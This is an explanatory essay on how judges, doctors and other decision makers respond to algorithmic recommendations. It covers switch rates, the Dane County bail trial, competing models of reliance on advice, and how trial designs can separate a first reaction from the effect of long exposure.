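# How Human Decision Makers Respond to Algorithmic Recommendations Outside Criminal Justice

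## What does it mean to respond to an algorithm's recommendation?

Hospitals, universities, employers and public agencies use algorithms to advise the people who decide individual cases. Hospital software flags patients who may be developing sepsis, a university's system lists students who seem likely to drop out, and recruiting software ranks job applicants. A person still makes the final decision and may follow the advice or ignore it. The tool's effect on patients, students and applicants therefore depends on its accuracy and on how far the doctor, teacher or recruiter acts on its advice.

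Much of the research on this question comes from American criminal courts, where judges deciding on bail often see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, use the term "judge responsiveness" for how readily an algorithm's advice sways the person who receives it. Earlier studies mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of each judge. Raji and Liu argue that it rises as the judge sees recommendations in a larger share of cases and falls as more of those recommendations flag high risk or turn out to be wrong.

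Raji and Liu tested their argument only in simulations. They took the records of one bail experiment in Wisconsin, assigned the cases to simulated judges whose decisions followed their equations, and measured how much the tool's estimated effect changed. It changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. These results show what would follow if the equations held, and Raji and Liu present them as a numerical illustration. They nonetheless conclude, relying on earlier work in psychology, economics and human-computer interaction, that the factors behind responsiveness "apply more broadly than the criminal justice domain". They knew of trials in healthcare and education but found none with data they could readily use.

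### Agreement and responsiveness

Raji and Liu's model starts from the default decision, which is what the person would have decided in a given case without seeing the algorithm's output. The recommendation is the action indicated by the output. Sometimes the screen shows this action directly ("release"), and sometimes it shows only a score, which official guidelines match to an action.

A person can respond to a recommendation only when they see it and it contradicts the default decision. Responsiveness is the probability *J* that they then adopt the recommendation instead of keeping the default. If they do not see the recommendation, or it matches the default, the default stands.

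Studies often report the agreement rate instead, which is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. It is easy to compute, but on its own it does not show that the recommendations influenced the decisions, because a doctor and an algorithm that work from the same chart will often reach the same conclusion independently. Suppose a doctor's decisions match the recommendations 90% of the time. Responsiveness is zero if the default decisions already matched in 90% of cases, and 0.9 if they never matched. Raji and Liu point out that responsiveness is a lower bound on agreement, but this is of little help in estimating responsiveness from the agreement rate.

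It is easy to mistake agreeing with a recommendation for following it. In *Man and Machine*, a careful review of risk scores in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write that judges who received the score in the Wisconsin experiment followed its recommendations 70% of the time. But decisions also matched the recommendation 70% of the time in cases where the judge did not receive the score, and so could not have been following it.

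Responsiveness also differs from automation bias, although Raji and Liu use the two terms almost interchangeably. Automation bias means following a recommendation even when other available information shows that it is wrong. A doctor who drops a mistaken diagnosis because the software suggested the right one has responded to the recommendation without showing automation bias.

### The switch rate

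Researchers can rarely observe what a person who saw a recommendation would have decided without it. They can instead hide the recommendation in a random half of the cases. The algorithm still produces a recommendation for each hidden case, so researchers can count how often the unaided decision matches it.

The agreement rate is *a₀* when the recommendation is hidden and *a₁* when it is shown. Under Raji and Liu's decision rule, a decision matches a shown recommendation either because the person's default already matched it or because the person switched to it, which happens in a fraction *J* of the cases where the default did not match.

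*a₁* = *a₀* + (1 − *a₀*) × *J*

Solving for *J* gives the switch rate:

*J* = (*a₁* − *a₀*) / (1 − *a₀*)

Suppose 80% of decisions match an algorithm's recommendation when decision makers can't see it, and 90% match when they can. Out of every 100 decisions, 20 could have switched to match the recommendation, and 10 did, so the switch rate is 0.5. The ten-point rise in agreement looks small because most decisions would have matched anyway.

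The calculation subtracts switches away from the recommendation from switches towards it, so it can understate responsiveness. Raji and Liu's rule does not allow for switches away, but a contrarian, or someone who reconsiders a case after seeing the score, may well make them. Suppose that in the same 100 cases the person switches towards the recommendation in 14 of the 20 disagreements and away from it in 4 of the 80 agreements. Agreement is again 90% and the calculated switch rate is again 0.5, although the true responsiveness is 0.7. The error grows as initial agreement rises, because there are more agreements to lose and fewer disagreements to divide by.

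A second assumption matters more for the claim about exposure: that decisions in the hidden cases show what the person would have done had the tool never existed. Someone who has seen hundreds of scores may have learned the algorithm's patterns and may apply them when the score is hidden. If that raises unaided agreement from 80% to 85% while assisted agreement stays at 90%, the switch rate drops from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the tool's total influence has not shrunk. Raji and Liu mention that a judge might infer patterns for cases without a score, but their equations don't account for this.

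Some laboratory experiments ask for a judgment before the advice and again after it, so researchers don't have to guess what participants would have decided without the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which participants changed their predictions about defendants in 7% of cases. That figure is not comparable with a switch rate because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the advice agreed with the participant's first prediction.

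### The Dane County trial

We can apply the formula to the Wisconsin experiment, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran in Dane County and reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. At a first court appearance there, a judge either releases the arrested person on a signature bond (a signed promise to come back) or requires cash bail (a deposit that the person must pay to go free). The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A rule then combines these scores with other considerations to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

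Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not foresee or manipulate the numbers, so the assignment was close to random. In all cases the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family, which the algorithm did not use. The data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases, which a single judge decided on 274 dates.

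Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall impact on the judge's decisions. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it, but these similar rates don't show whether the judge ignored the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, reports the counts needed to check. The percentages and switch rates below follow from those counts.

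| Recommendation | Agreement without the score | Agreement with the score | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 0.23 |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 0.15 |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | 0.19 |

So the judge did respond to the recommendations. Recommending cash bail made the judge more likely to impose it, and recommending a signature bond made the judge less likely to, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average. Overall agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Even if the baseline agreement rate were known exactly, the margin of error for the switch rate would run from about 0.06 to 0.32, and the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the judge misclassified defendants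 as often with the score as without it.

Raji and Liu looked at the same records day by day. Agreement averaged 70.1% in treated cases (those in which the judge saw the recommendation) and 65.9% in untreated ones, which implies a switch rate near 0.12. This estimate is rough, and the switch rate of 0.19 is better. An average over days gives a case on a quiet day more weight than a case on a busy one, and because the judge handled about seven cases per date, a day's rate for treated cases often rests on three or four decisions. The daily averages are also odd because agreement over all cases is 71.2%, higher than in either group, whereas in a simple count of cases the overall rate must lie between the two.

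The daily figures are also the paper's only evidence that responsiveness might depend on exposure, which here means the share of a day's cases in which the judge saw the score. The correlation between that share and agreement was 0.26 in treated cases and −0.18 in untreated ones. The correlation in treated cases is positive, as Raji and Liu's hypothesis predicts, but they rightly call it far from conclusive. It accounts for only about 7% of the day-to-day variation in agreement, and it comes from one judge.

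It might also be partly an artefact. If days with no treated cases were recorded as days of zero agreement among treated cases, and likewise for untreated cases, the coding alone would produce a positive correlation in the treated group and a negative one in the untreated group. It would also pull both groups' averages below the overall figure, which is the oddity just described. The trial data are public, so anyone could check this. Such a coding error would not obviously explain the further correlation of 0.24 that Raji and Liu report for the following day.

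Imai and colleagues had tested for a similar spillover, in which showing the score in some cases affects the judge's decisions in others. They found no sign that the share of treated cases on one court date changed the decisions on the next (p = 0.71). This result rules out little, because by their own power analysis the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if going from no treated cases to all treated cases multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test also measured harshness, so it could have missed a judge who became more responsive in both directions. Raji and Liu add that reshuffling the order of cases cannot reveal the influence of long-run exposure, because the judge's overall share of treated cases stays near one half whatever the order.

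### From courtrooms to other fields

Other studies of courts confirm that recommendations can change decisions, by amounts that vary with the setting. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined Kentucky, where judges already saw whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A law of June 2011 added a recommendation of no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Before the law, judges had allowed release without money bail in only 32% of these cases (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Such lenient decisions then rose by half, a switch rate of roughly 0.24. Part of the rise may reflect the law's requirement that judges consider the risk levels at all. Albright attributes a 30 to 40% increase in lenient decisions in cases near the cut-off to the recommendation itself, perhaps because it shielded judges from blame if a release went wrong. *Algorithmic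 Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined sentencing in Virginia, where a tool recommended diverting nonviolent offenders with low scores from jail or prison. Those who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who scored just too high, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration did not change, because judges were harsher on people with high scores, and the published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety.

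The 2019 paper also reports that Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over the years. Researchers can learn whether people respond to a recommendation at all by comparing cases with and without it, as in Dane County. But to learn whether exposure changes how much people respond, they must compare people or periods with more and less exposure, and the difference in exposure must not have arisen for reasons that also affect the decisions. The decline in Virginia could reflect disappointment with the tool, but it could equally reflect new judges, different defendants or a shift in sentencing policy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who judge the effects of risk scores on bail and sentencing to be modest at most, call for more studies that follow the same decision makers over time.

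The answer to the second question also depends on how exposure is defined. In Raji and Liu's main equation, it is the share of past cases in which the person saw a recommendation. It could also be the number of recommendations seen or the months spent working with the tool, and these measures can differ. In the Dane County trial, the judge's share stayed around one half for the whole period, so exposure hardly varied by that measure. But the number of cases in which the judge had seen a score during the trial rose from zero to 948 in the interim data, which cover only the first 12 of about 30 months.

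## Why might responsiveness rise or fall with experience?

Raji and Liu give three reasons, each with its own formula, why past cases might change how readily a person follows the next recommendation. People may come to rely on recommendations they usually see, lack the capacity to act on every high-risk flag when there are many, or stop trusting the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Economists and management scientists have built other models of how people use advice, which start from different premises and often lead to different predictions.

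### The three formulas

Under Raji and Liu's decision rule, a person who sees a recommendation that contradicts their default decision adopts it with probability *J*. Raji and Liu recalculate *J* after every case. Suppose the person has decided *i* cases so far. *T* is the number of treated cases among them, *H* the number of treated cases with a high-risk flag, and *E* the number of treated cases in which the algorithm's prediction turned out to be wrong. The person starts from a baseline responsiveness *b*, and *f* is a function that grows with the share in brackets. Responsiveness in the next case is then one of the following:

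- Exposure: *J* = *b* + *f*(*T* / *i*)
- Limited capacity: *J* = *b* − *f*(*H* / *i*)
- Low trust: *J* = *b* − *f*(*E* / *i*)

In some of their simulations, Raji and Liu use a straight line for *f*, *f*(*x*) = *ax*. For exposure they set *a* = 1 − *b*, so that a person who sees a recommendation in every case always adopts it. For capacity and trust they set *a* = *b*, so that a person who sees a high-risk flag in every case, or an error in every case, never adopts the recommendation. The table applies these lines to an invented run of ten cases with *b* = 0.6. The last three columns give *J* for the next case.

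| Case | What the person sees | Exposure | Capacity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk, correct | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | High risk, correct | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | High risk, wrong | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5 | Nothing | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 6 | Low risk, correct | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Nothing | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 8 | High risk, correct | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
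| 9 | Low risk, wrong | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Nothing | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

By the end, the person has seen six recommendations, including three high-risk flags and two errors. Responsiveness in the eleventh case is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 under the exposure formula, 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42 under the capacity formula, and 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 under the trust formula.

Raji and Liu also use an all-or-nothing version. A person follows every recommendation if the share of treated cases exceeds a cut-off, and otherwise follows none. For flags and errors, the person instead follows every recommendation only while the share stays below the cut-off. With a cut-off of one half for exposure, the person in the table would follow every recommendation from now on. With the cut-offs in Raji and Liu's simulations (0.15 or 0.2 for flags, 0.15 for errors), the same person would follow none.

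### What the formulas imply

The exposure formula uses the share of cases that were treated and leaves out the length of experience, so six treated cases out of ten give the same responsiveness as 6,000 out of 10,000. If a hospital's software shows a recommendation for every patient, the share is 100% from the first patient onward, and the formula gives a doctor the same responsiveness in her tenth year with the software as on her second day. The formula therefore models consistency, in which people settle on one way of working according to how often the tool is available. A model of habit would need a count of cases or a length of time.

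The formula could approximate a habit if it also counted the cases a doctor decided before the tool arrived. After 1,000 patients without the software and 1,000 with it, the share she had seen with it would be one half, and that share would keep rising for years. Raji and Liu start counting at the first case of the experiment and don't discuss earlier practice.

The formula gives every past case equal weight, so responsiveness changes a lot at first and then hardly at all. In the table, a single recommendation raises *J* from 0.6 to 1. After 1,000 cases, half of them treated, a day with seven treated cases would raise *J* by about 0.001. The formula therefore can't explain the day-to-day correlations in the Dane County trial, though a different model, in which the decision maker has a short memory, might.

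The capacity and trust formulas both divide by all cases, including those in which the person sees no recommendation, so hiding a recommendation restores responsiveness. In the table, the person sees a wrong prediction in case 4 and nothing in case 5, and trust rises from 0.45 to 0.48 although nothing has happened to justify the increase. For the same reason, a tool that is wrong in a third of its recommendations reduces trust twice as much when the person sees its recommendation in every case as when they see it in half.

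More exposure lowers responsiveness under the capacity and trust formulas and raises it under the exposure formula. Raji and Liu say that the three factors may act at the same time, although they model them separately. If the adjustments add up, the person in the table has a responsiveness of 0.6 + 0.24 − 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.54. Showing this person every recommendation, with the same proportions of flags and errors, would reduce it to 0.50. With a tool that flags only 20% of cases and errs in 10%, it would instead be 0.82 at full exposure. The framework therefore doesn't predict whether responsiveness rises or falls with exposure, because that depends on the tool and on three slopes that nobody has measured.

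*J* also does not depend on the merits of the case. A person with a responsiveness of 0.5 adopts half of the good recommendations that contradict their default and half of the bad ones. The model therefore cannot represent someone who learns with practice to adopt the good recommendations and reject the bad ones.

Unaided decisions never change either, because the default decision is assumed to depend only on the case, so people can neither gain nor lose skill. Some theories of learning assume the opposite. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models how people learn while working with an AI assistant. In the model, people learn to judge for themselves by checking the advice, and they have less reason to check an assistant that has always been right. A very accurate tool might therefore teach its users less than one they know to be fallible, even if they receive correct feedback in every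 case. So far, this prediction rests on a simulation, and a test has only been proposed. If the prediction is right, the default decision will change with experience.

The trust formula also requires that the person learn the true outcome of each case before deciding the next one, whatever they decided. Many workplaces don't meet this requirement. Lenders never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and employers never see the work of people they turned away. Raji and Liu acknowledge that bail doesn't meet it either, since a jailed defendant has no chance to miss a court date. They still ran the trust simulation on bail data, using records that count detained defendants as having committed no offence. They suggest that medical diagnosis comes closer, because a patient's condition emerges whether or not the doctor acted on the prediction. But if a doctor gives antibiotics after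 a sepsis warning and the patient stays well, a correct warning may look like a false alarm.

### The evidence behind the formulas

Raji and Liu rely on general psychology for the exposure formula. They cite Tversky and Kahneman's work on framing, which showed that people choose differently between the same options when the wording changes. They also cite Luu and Stocker's experiments on perception, in which people first judged which way a pattern was tilted and then gave estimates of its angle that were biased towards that judgment. Raji and Liu cite no experiment that varied how often people received advice.

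Even if people like to be consistent, it isn't clear how a doctor who sees a score for half of her patients would respond. She could ignore the score so that she treats them all alike, which is the behaviour Raji and Liu mainly have in mind. She could also learn which patients tend to score high and apply that pattern to the rest. If she has practised for twenty years, she might ignore the score even when it appears for every patient, to stay consistent with her past decisions. A preference for consistency makes it plausible that people respond differently when only some cases have a score than when all do, but it doesn't establish that responsiveness rises steadily with the share of cases that have one.

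The evidence for the capacity formula is mixed, by Raji and Liu's own account. They cite research by Boutilier and colleagues on trials of services delivered by staff with limited time, where the measured benefit depends on how many providers the experimenters recruit. But a nurse who has no time to call a patient hasn't rejected the advice to call, and Raji and Liu concede that decision making differs from service provision. They also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues and by Goddard and colleagues as evidence that people with limited resources may rely on the algorithm too much, because thinking a case through takes more effort than accepting an answer. If so, the formula has the wrong sign for some settings.

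The formula also represents capacity poorly. It uses the share of cases flagged as high-risk, so a doctor with ten patients per shift and a doctor with a hundred count as equally overloaded if the share is the same. Under the formula, an overloaded doctor also becomes less responsive to every recommendation, including advice that a patient needs nothing, even though an exhausted doctor would more likely welcome that advice.

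The trust formula has the best support because researchers have tested its central idea directly. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and that observed accuracy could change the effect of stated accuracy. Raji and Liu report that many later studies found the same. *Verification Learning Theory* draws on a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had seen an automated aid fail checked its advice more. It therefore seems well established that errors reduce reliance, at least in the laboratory. Raji and Liu note that participants there are usually non-experts playing a role.

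It is less clear that errors reduce reliance in the way the formula describes. People who check more may reject more of the wrong recommendations and still adopt the right ones, but in the formula their response to both falls. The formula also treats all errors alike. Raji and Liu connect it with alert fatigue, which they attribute to false alarms, but a missed case lowers *J* by just as much. The sepsis software they cite made both kinds of error. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. A doctor may react very differently to a false alarm than to a missed case she discovers days later.

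### Learning from incomplete feedback

In Raji and Liu's trust formula, errors reduce responsiveness below the baseline, but correct predictions can never raise it above the baseline. Someone trying to find out how good a tool is should learn from both errors and correct predictions. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses what happens when such a person sees the truth only in some cases. In its example, a doctor uses a machine to help her decide whether to perform biopsies. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than her own judgment, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. But she finds out whether a patient needed the biopsy only if she performs it.

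A doctor's responsiveness depends on whether she believes the machine is better than she is. If they disagree, she follows the machine when she is confident that it is better and her own judgment when she is confident that it is worse. When she is unsure, she either performs a biopsy only if both favour it or performs one if either does, depending on how accurate each is and how likely disease must be before she will act.

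A worked example shows how the missing feedback misleads the doctor. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients need a biopsy. A better machine flags 90% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80, while a worse machine flags 70% and 30%. The doctor's own accuracy lies between the two. She has the better machine and, for now, trusts it. Out of 100 patients, she performs 26 biopsies, which reveal 18 correct flags and 8 false alarms.

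Each correct flag multiplies her odds that the machine is the better one by only 9/7, because a worse machine would also have caught most of these patients. Each false alarm divides the odds by three. The false alarms outweigh the correct flags, so she loses confidence in the machine even though it is the better one. The machine also correctly cleared 72 patients. Knowing this would have more than restored her confidence, but those patients had no biopsies, so she never finds out.

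Once her trust is low enough, she goes back to her own judgment and biopsies some patients the machine would have cleared. The results often show that the machine was right, her trust recovers, and the cycle begins again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her belief never settles if the machine is better and the share of patients who need a biopsy is at or below a critical value. With the figures above, their equations give a critical value of about 33%.

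The opposite error is possible when the machine is worse than the doctor and most patients need the procedure. A doctor who follows such a machine sees many correct flags and few false alarms, and she may become permanently convinced that it is better than she is. In the example, this can happen when more than about 65% of patients need a biopsy. A moderate bias against the machine changes how confident the doctor must be in it before she starts to follow it, but both errors remain possible.

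In this account, responsiveness can rise, fall or swing back and forth with experience, depending on how many cases the doctor has verified. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, which describes the research, points out that the way doctors receive feedback can be enough to make them regularly overrule a good algorithm, even if they don't dislike algorithms.

The result depends on the doctor learning only from cases in which she acted, although the other cases also contain information. The better machine flags 26 patients in 100 and the worse one 38, so a doctor who knew these rates could tell the machines apart by counting flags, without doing any biopsies. Experiments would have to test the model's assumption that professionals overlook such clues.

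### Attention and blame

Other accounts explain reliance on advice without any learning. In one family of models, people know how accurate the tool is, but studying a case themselves takes effort. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) applies this idea to machine predictions. In its model, the decision maker chooses how closely to examine each case by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the mental effort. According to *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), this model has two possible states of the world and two possible actions, and predictions never make decisions worse on average in it.

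Chen and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of actions if there are only two possible states, such as healthy or ill. With three or more states, it can fail. In their example, 30% of patients would benefit a little from a treatment (a value of 1), 10% are severely ill and would benefit a lot (3), and the remaining 60% would be harmed (−3). Treating everyone would do more harm than good, and treating no one would leave the severely ill without help, so a doctor without advice investigates before she decides. Advice can make her confident enough to skip the investigation, even when investigating would have revealed something useful.

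This doctor is not biased. The effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses, but the lost accuracy harms her patients. Chen and colleagues also found that whenever some piece of advice can do harm, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and then improves them. A mediocre tool may therefore do harm where an excellent one would help.

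Under this account, a person under time pressure should rely on advice more, because time to examine the case is harder to spare. Raji and Liu's capacity formula implies the opposite. An experiment that varied workload but kept the tool and mix of cases the same could test which is right. The models of attention give no reason to expect responsiveness to change with experience itself, because they assume the decision maker knows the tool's accuracy from the beginning.

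Recommendations may also change the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. A doctor who skips a test and misses a disease is in more trouble if the software recommended the test. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this by adding a penalty to errors made by going against the recommendation. The penalty may come from an audit or a public outcry. It may also be purely psychological, if people treat the recommended action as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains.

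Suppose a doctor assigns a loss of 1 to a needless test and 3 to a missed disease. To minimize her expected loss, she orders the test when the risk of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%. Suppose she also faces a penalty of 1 for any error made against the software's recommendation. If the software recommends the test, skipping it and missing the disease carries a loss of 4, so she orders the test at any risk above 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. If the software advises against the test, ordering it needlessly carries a loss of 2, so she orders it only above 2 / (2 + 3) = 40%. Between 20% and 40%, she does whatever the software recommends. Her risk estimate already takes the recommendation into account as evidence, so the penalty makes her follow it more than its accuracy warrants.

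Albright's suggestion that a lenient recommendation shielded Kentucky's judges from blame fits this account well. On this account, responsiveness would stay the same over a career unless the penalties changed, for instance because a hospital began to review every override. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold a recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, because a doctor without a recommendation fears no penalty and can fully use what she knows. Under Raji and Liu's exposure formula, withholding some recommendations would make her less responsive to the ones she does receive.

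### What each account predicts

The table shows how responsiveness should change under each account when only one condition changes. In practice, the conditions tend to change together. For example, lowering the score at which a tool flags a patient produces more flags and usually more false alarms. The models of attention and blame make the distinctive prediction that people should then respond less to flags and more to all-clears, because each flag becomes weaker evidence and each all-clear becomes stronger evidence. Under the capacity formula, people respond less to both.

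| Account | Larger share of cases treated | More high-risk flags | Higher accuracy | More feedback on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure formula | Rises | No change | No change | No change |
| Capacity formula | Falls | Falls | No change | No change |
| Trust formula | Falls, unless the tool never errs | No change unless errors increase | Rises, if outcomes are visible | Falls as errors come to light |
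| Learning from incomplete feedback | Share is irrelevant; the number of verified cases matters | Unclear: more checks, but more visible false alarms | Rises only if the verified cases reveal it | Moves towards the level the tool deserves |
| Costly attention | No change | Falls for flags, rises for all-clears | Rises | No change, because accuracy is already known |
| Penalty for overruling | No change | Falls for flags, rises for all-clears | Rises | Rises if others can see mistakes made against the advice |

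## How can an experiment separate a first reaction from the effect of long exposure?

Trials that compare cases with and without a recommendation can't separate a first reaction from the effect of long exposure, because they assume that a person's decision in one case doesn't depend on what they saw in earlier ones.

### The assumption that cases are independent

In a trial of a medical decision aid, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) means that showing a doctor the recommendation for one patient has no effect on her decision about another. There are then only two possible decisions for each patient, one if the doctor sees the recommendation and one if she doesn't, and the trial estimates the average difference between them.

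Imai and colleagues assumed that the cases in Dane County didn't affect each other. They thought this reasonable because they analysed only each person's first arrest, which rules out any influence from the same defendant appearing twice. But the same judge decided all 1,891 cases and could carry habits from one to the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score didn't make the judge more accurate, but they used data from the same trial, so their finding also describes a judge who saw the score in only half of the cases.

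Raji and Liu prove that SUTVA fails if responsiveness depends on past exposure. Their proof compares two histories. Suppose a doctor follows the exposure formula with a baseline of 0.3 and a slope of 0.5, and she now sees a recommendation that contradicts her default decision. If she saw no recommendations for her earlier patients, she adopts this one with probability 0.3. If she saw one for every earlier patient, the probability is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The patient and the recommendation are the same in both histories, but her decision will often differ, so showing the recommendation does not have a single effect. The capacity and trust formulas also violate the assumption, but in them past exposure makes her less likely to adopt the recommendation.

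### Randomising cases or decision makers

Raji and Liu's Proposition 5.3 shows how this affects the result of a trial. Suppose a tool recommends a test for 25 of every 100 patients whom doctors would not have tested, and advises against it for 5 whom they would have tested. The net disagreement is 0.2, because the share of patients tested would rise by 20 percentage points if doctors adopted every recommendation. Two identical doctors, with the baseline and slope given above, take part in one of two trials:

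- **Randomising cases.** Each doctor sees the recommendation for a random half of her patients. Her responsiveness settles near 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, so showing a recommendation raises the testing rate by 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11.
- **Randomising decision makers.** One doctor sees the recommendation for every patient and the other for none. The first doctor's responsiveness is 0.8, so the testing rate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 higher among her patients.

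A hospital that plans to show the tool's advice for every patient needs the second figure. Randomising cases would understate the effect by 5 percentage points, or almost a third. In general, the gap is half the slope times the net disagreement.

The sign reverses if exposure lowers responsiveness. Under the capacity formula, with the same baseline and slope and a tool that flags 40% of patients, randomising cases gives an effect of 0.04 and randomising doctors gives 0.02. Under the trust formula, with a tool that errs for 20% of patients, the figures are 0.05 and 0.04. Researchers who don't know which formula applies can't correct the result of a case-randomised trial, because they don't know whether it is too low or too high.

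The average effect can also be zero even when people respond to recommendations, if changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they nearly did in Dane County. Suppose the tool recommends a test for 15 patients the doctor would not have tested and advises against it for 15 she would have tested. If she follows every recommendation, she changes 30 decisions but orders the same number of tests, so both trials show an average effect of zero.

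The switch rate avoids this problem because it counts changes in both directions as agreement with the tool. It would be 0.55 in the first trial and 0.8 in the second. But it still depends on exposure, so the rate of 0.19 in Dane County might have been different if the judge had seen the score in every case.

Two doctors would not be enough for a real trial, because one may order more tests than the other. Even with many doctors, comparing full exposure with none gives only the total of 0.8 and doesn't show how much of it is baseline. Economists who study spillovers often vary the share of people treated in each group, for instance by offering help to most job seekers in some labour markets and to few in others. If researchers assigned doctors to see recommendations for 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of patients, the exposure formula would predict switch rates of about 0.43, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.8. Raji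 and Liu call for more study of such designs in trials of decision aids.

Their simulations show how much the choice of design could matter in the Dane County data. In one comparison, two simulated judges either each saw the score in half of their cases, or one saw it in every case and the other in none. In another, three judges either had equal exposure or saw the score in about 90%, 45% and 15% of their cases. The all-or-nothing split produced the largest changes. The tenfold change for non-white women may be unreliable because the data contain only 154 such cases, 23 of which ended in cash bail, so a few simulated switches can change the estimate a great deal.

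The simulations also treat the real judge's decision as the default, even when the judge had seen the score and might already have followed it. The share of decisions that turned out to be correct typically changed about a tenth as much as the decisions themselves. Another simulation varied the score at which the tool recommends detention, but it is hard to use because the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether a lower threshold reduces or increases the measured effect.

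### The dispute over the spillover test

Imai and colleagues found no sign of spillover from one court date to the next. For every second court date, they recorded the share of cases on the previous date in which the judge had seen the score. They then randomly redrew the assignments for those previous dates many times and checked whether the real shares predicted the judge's decisions better than the redrawn ones. The test could not detect whether one case influenced the next on the same day, because the data don't record the order of cases within a day.

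Raji and Liu are right that the test can't detect an effect of long-run exposure, because redrawing the assignments leaves the judge's overall share of treated cases near one half. But the daily correlations they report would require a judge with a short memory, and the test could in principle detect such a judge.

The test had little power even for that purpose, as Imai and colleagues acknowledged and Wang and Baiocchi (2026) also mention in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. With about seven cases per date, the share of treated cases on the previous date typically varied only between 30% and 70%. More data from the same judge would reveal little about long exposure, because the number of scores the judge had seen increased with time on the bench, and the trial had no comparable judge who was new to the tool.

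### Four effects of repeated exposure

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects of a tool by comparing decision makers with different histories at the same point in time.

| Effect | Decision maker who... | Compared with one who... |
|---|---|---|
| Global | has seen a recommendation in every case, including this one | has never seen one |
| Immediate | sees a recommendation for the first time in this case | has never seen one |
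| Habituation | has seen a recommendation in every case, including this one | sees one for the first time in this case |
| Skilling | saw a recommendation in every earlier case but not in this one | has never seen one |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. Suppose that, a year after a hospital introduces a tool, doctors who have never used it make 70% of diagnoses correctly. Doctors using it for the first time get 80% right, those who have used it all year get 76%, and those who have just lost it after a year of use get 66%. The immediate effect is +10 percentage points, the habituation effect is −4 and the global effect is +6. The skilling effect is −4 because a year with the tool has made doctors worse at diagnosing without it. Researchers have recently looked for this kind of loss in colonoscopy.

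Researchers who measured only the global effect would conclude that the tool helps but miss that its benefit declines. The benefit might decline because doctors accept wrong advice or because they ignore good advice, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which. If researchers have recorded the recommendations, they can also check whether doctors came to agree with the tool more often when it was wrong or less often when it was right. If a tool does harm at first and helps later, doctors could practise with it before they use it on real patients.

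The comparisons must be made at the same time because other things besides exposure change. Suppose the tool's global effect was 12 points at launch and 6 points a year later. Doctors may have improved on their own in the meantime, so that a first-time user now gains 10 points instead of 12. In that case, habituation accounts for only 4 of the 6 points lost.

Wang and Baiocchi define the effects in terms of patients' outcomes, but researchers can apply the same comparisons to agreement with the algorithm. The immediate effect shows whether people respond to a recommendation, and the habituation effect shows whether exposure changes their response. Doctors who have never used the tool also provide a better baseline for the switch rate, because they can't have learned the algorithm's patterns from it.

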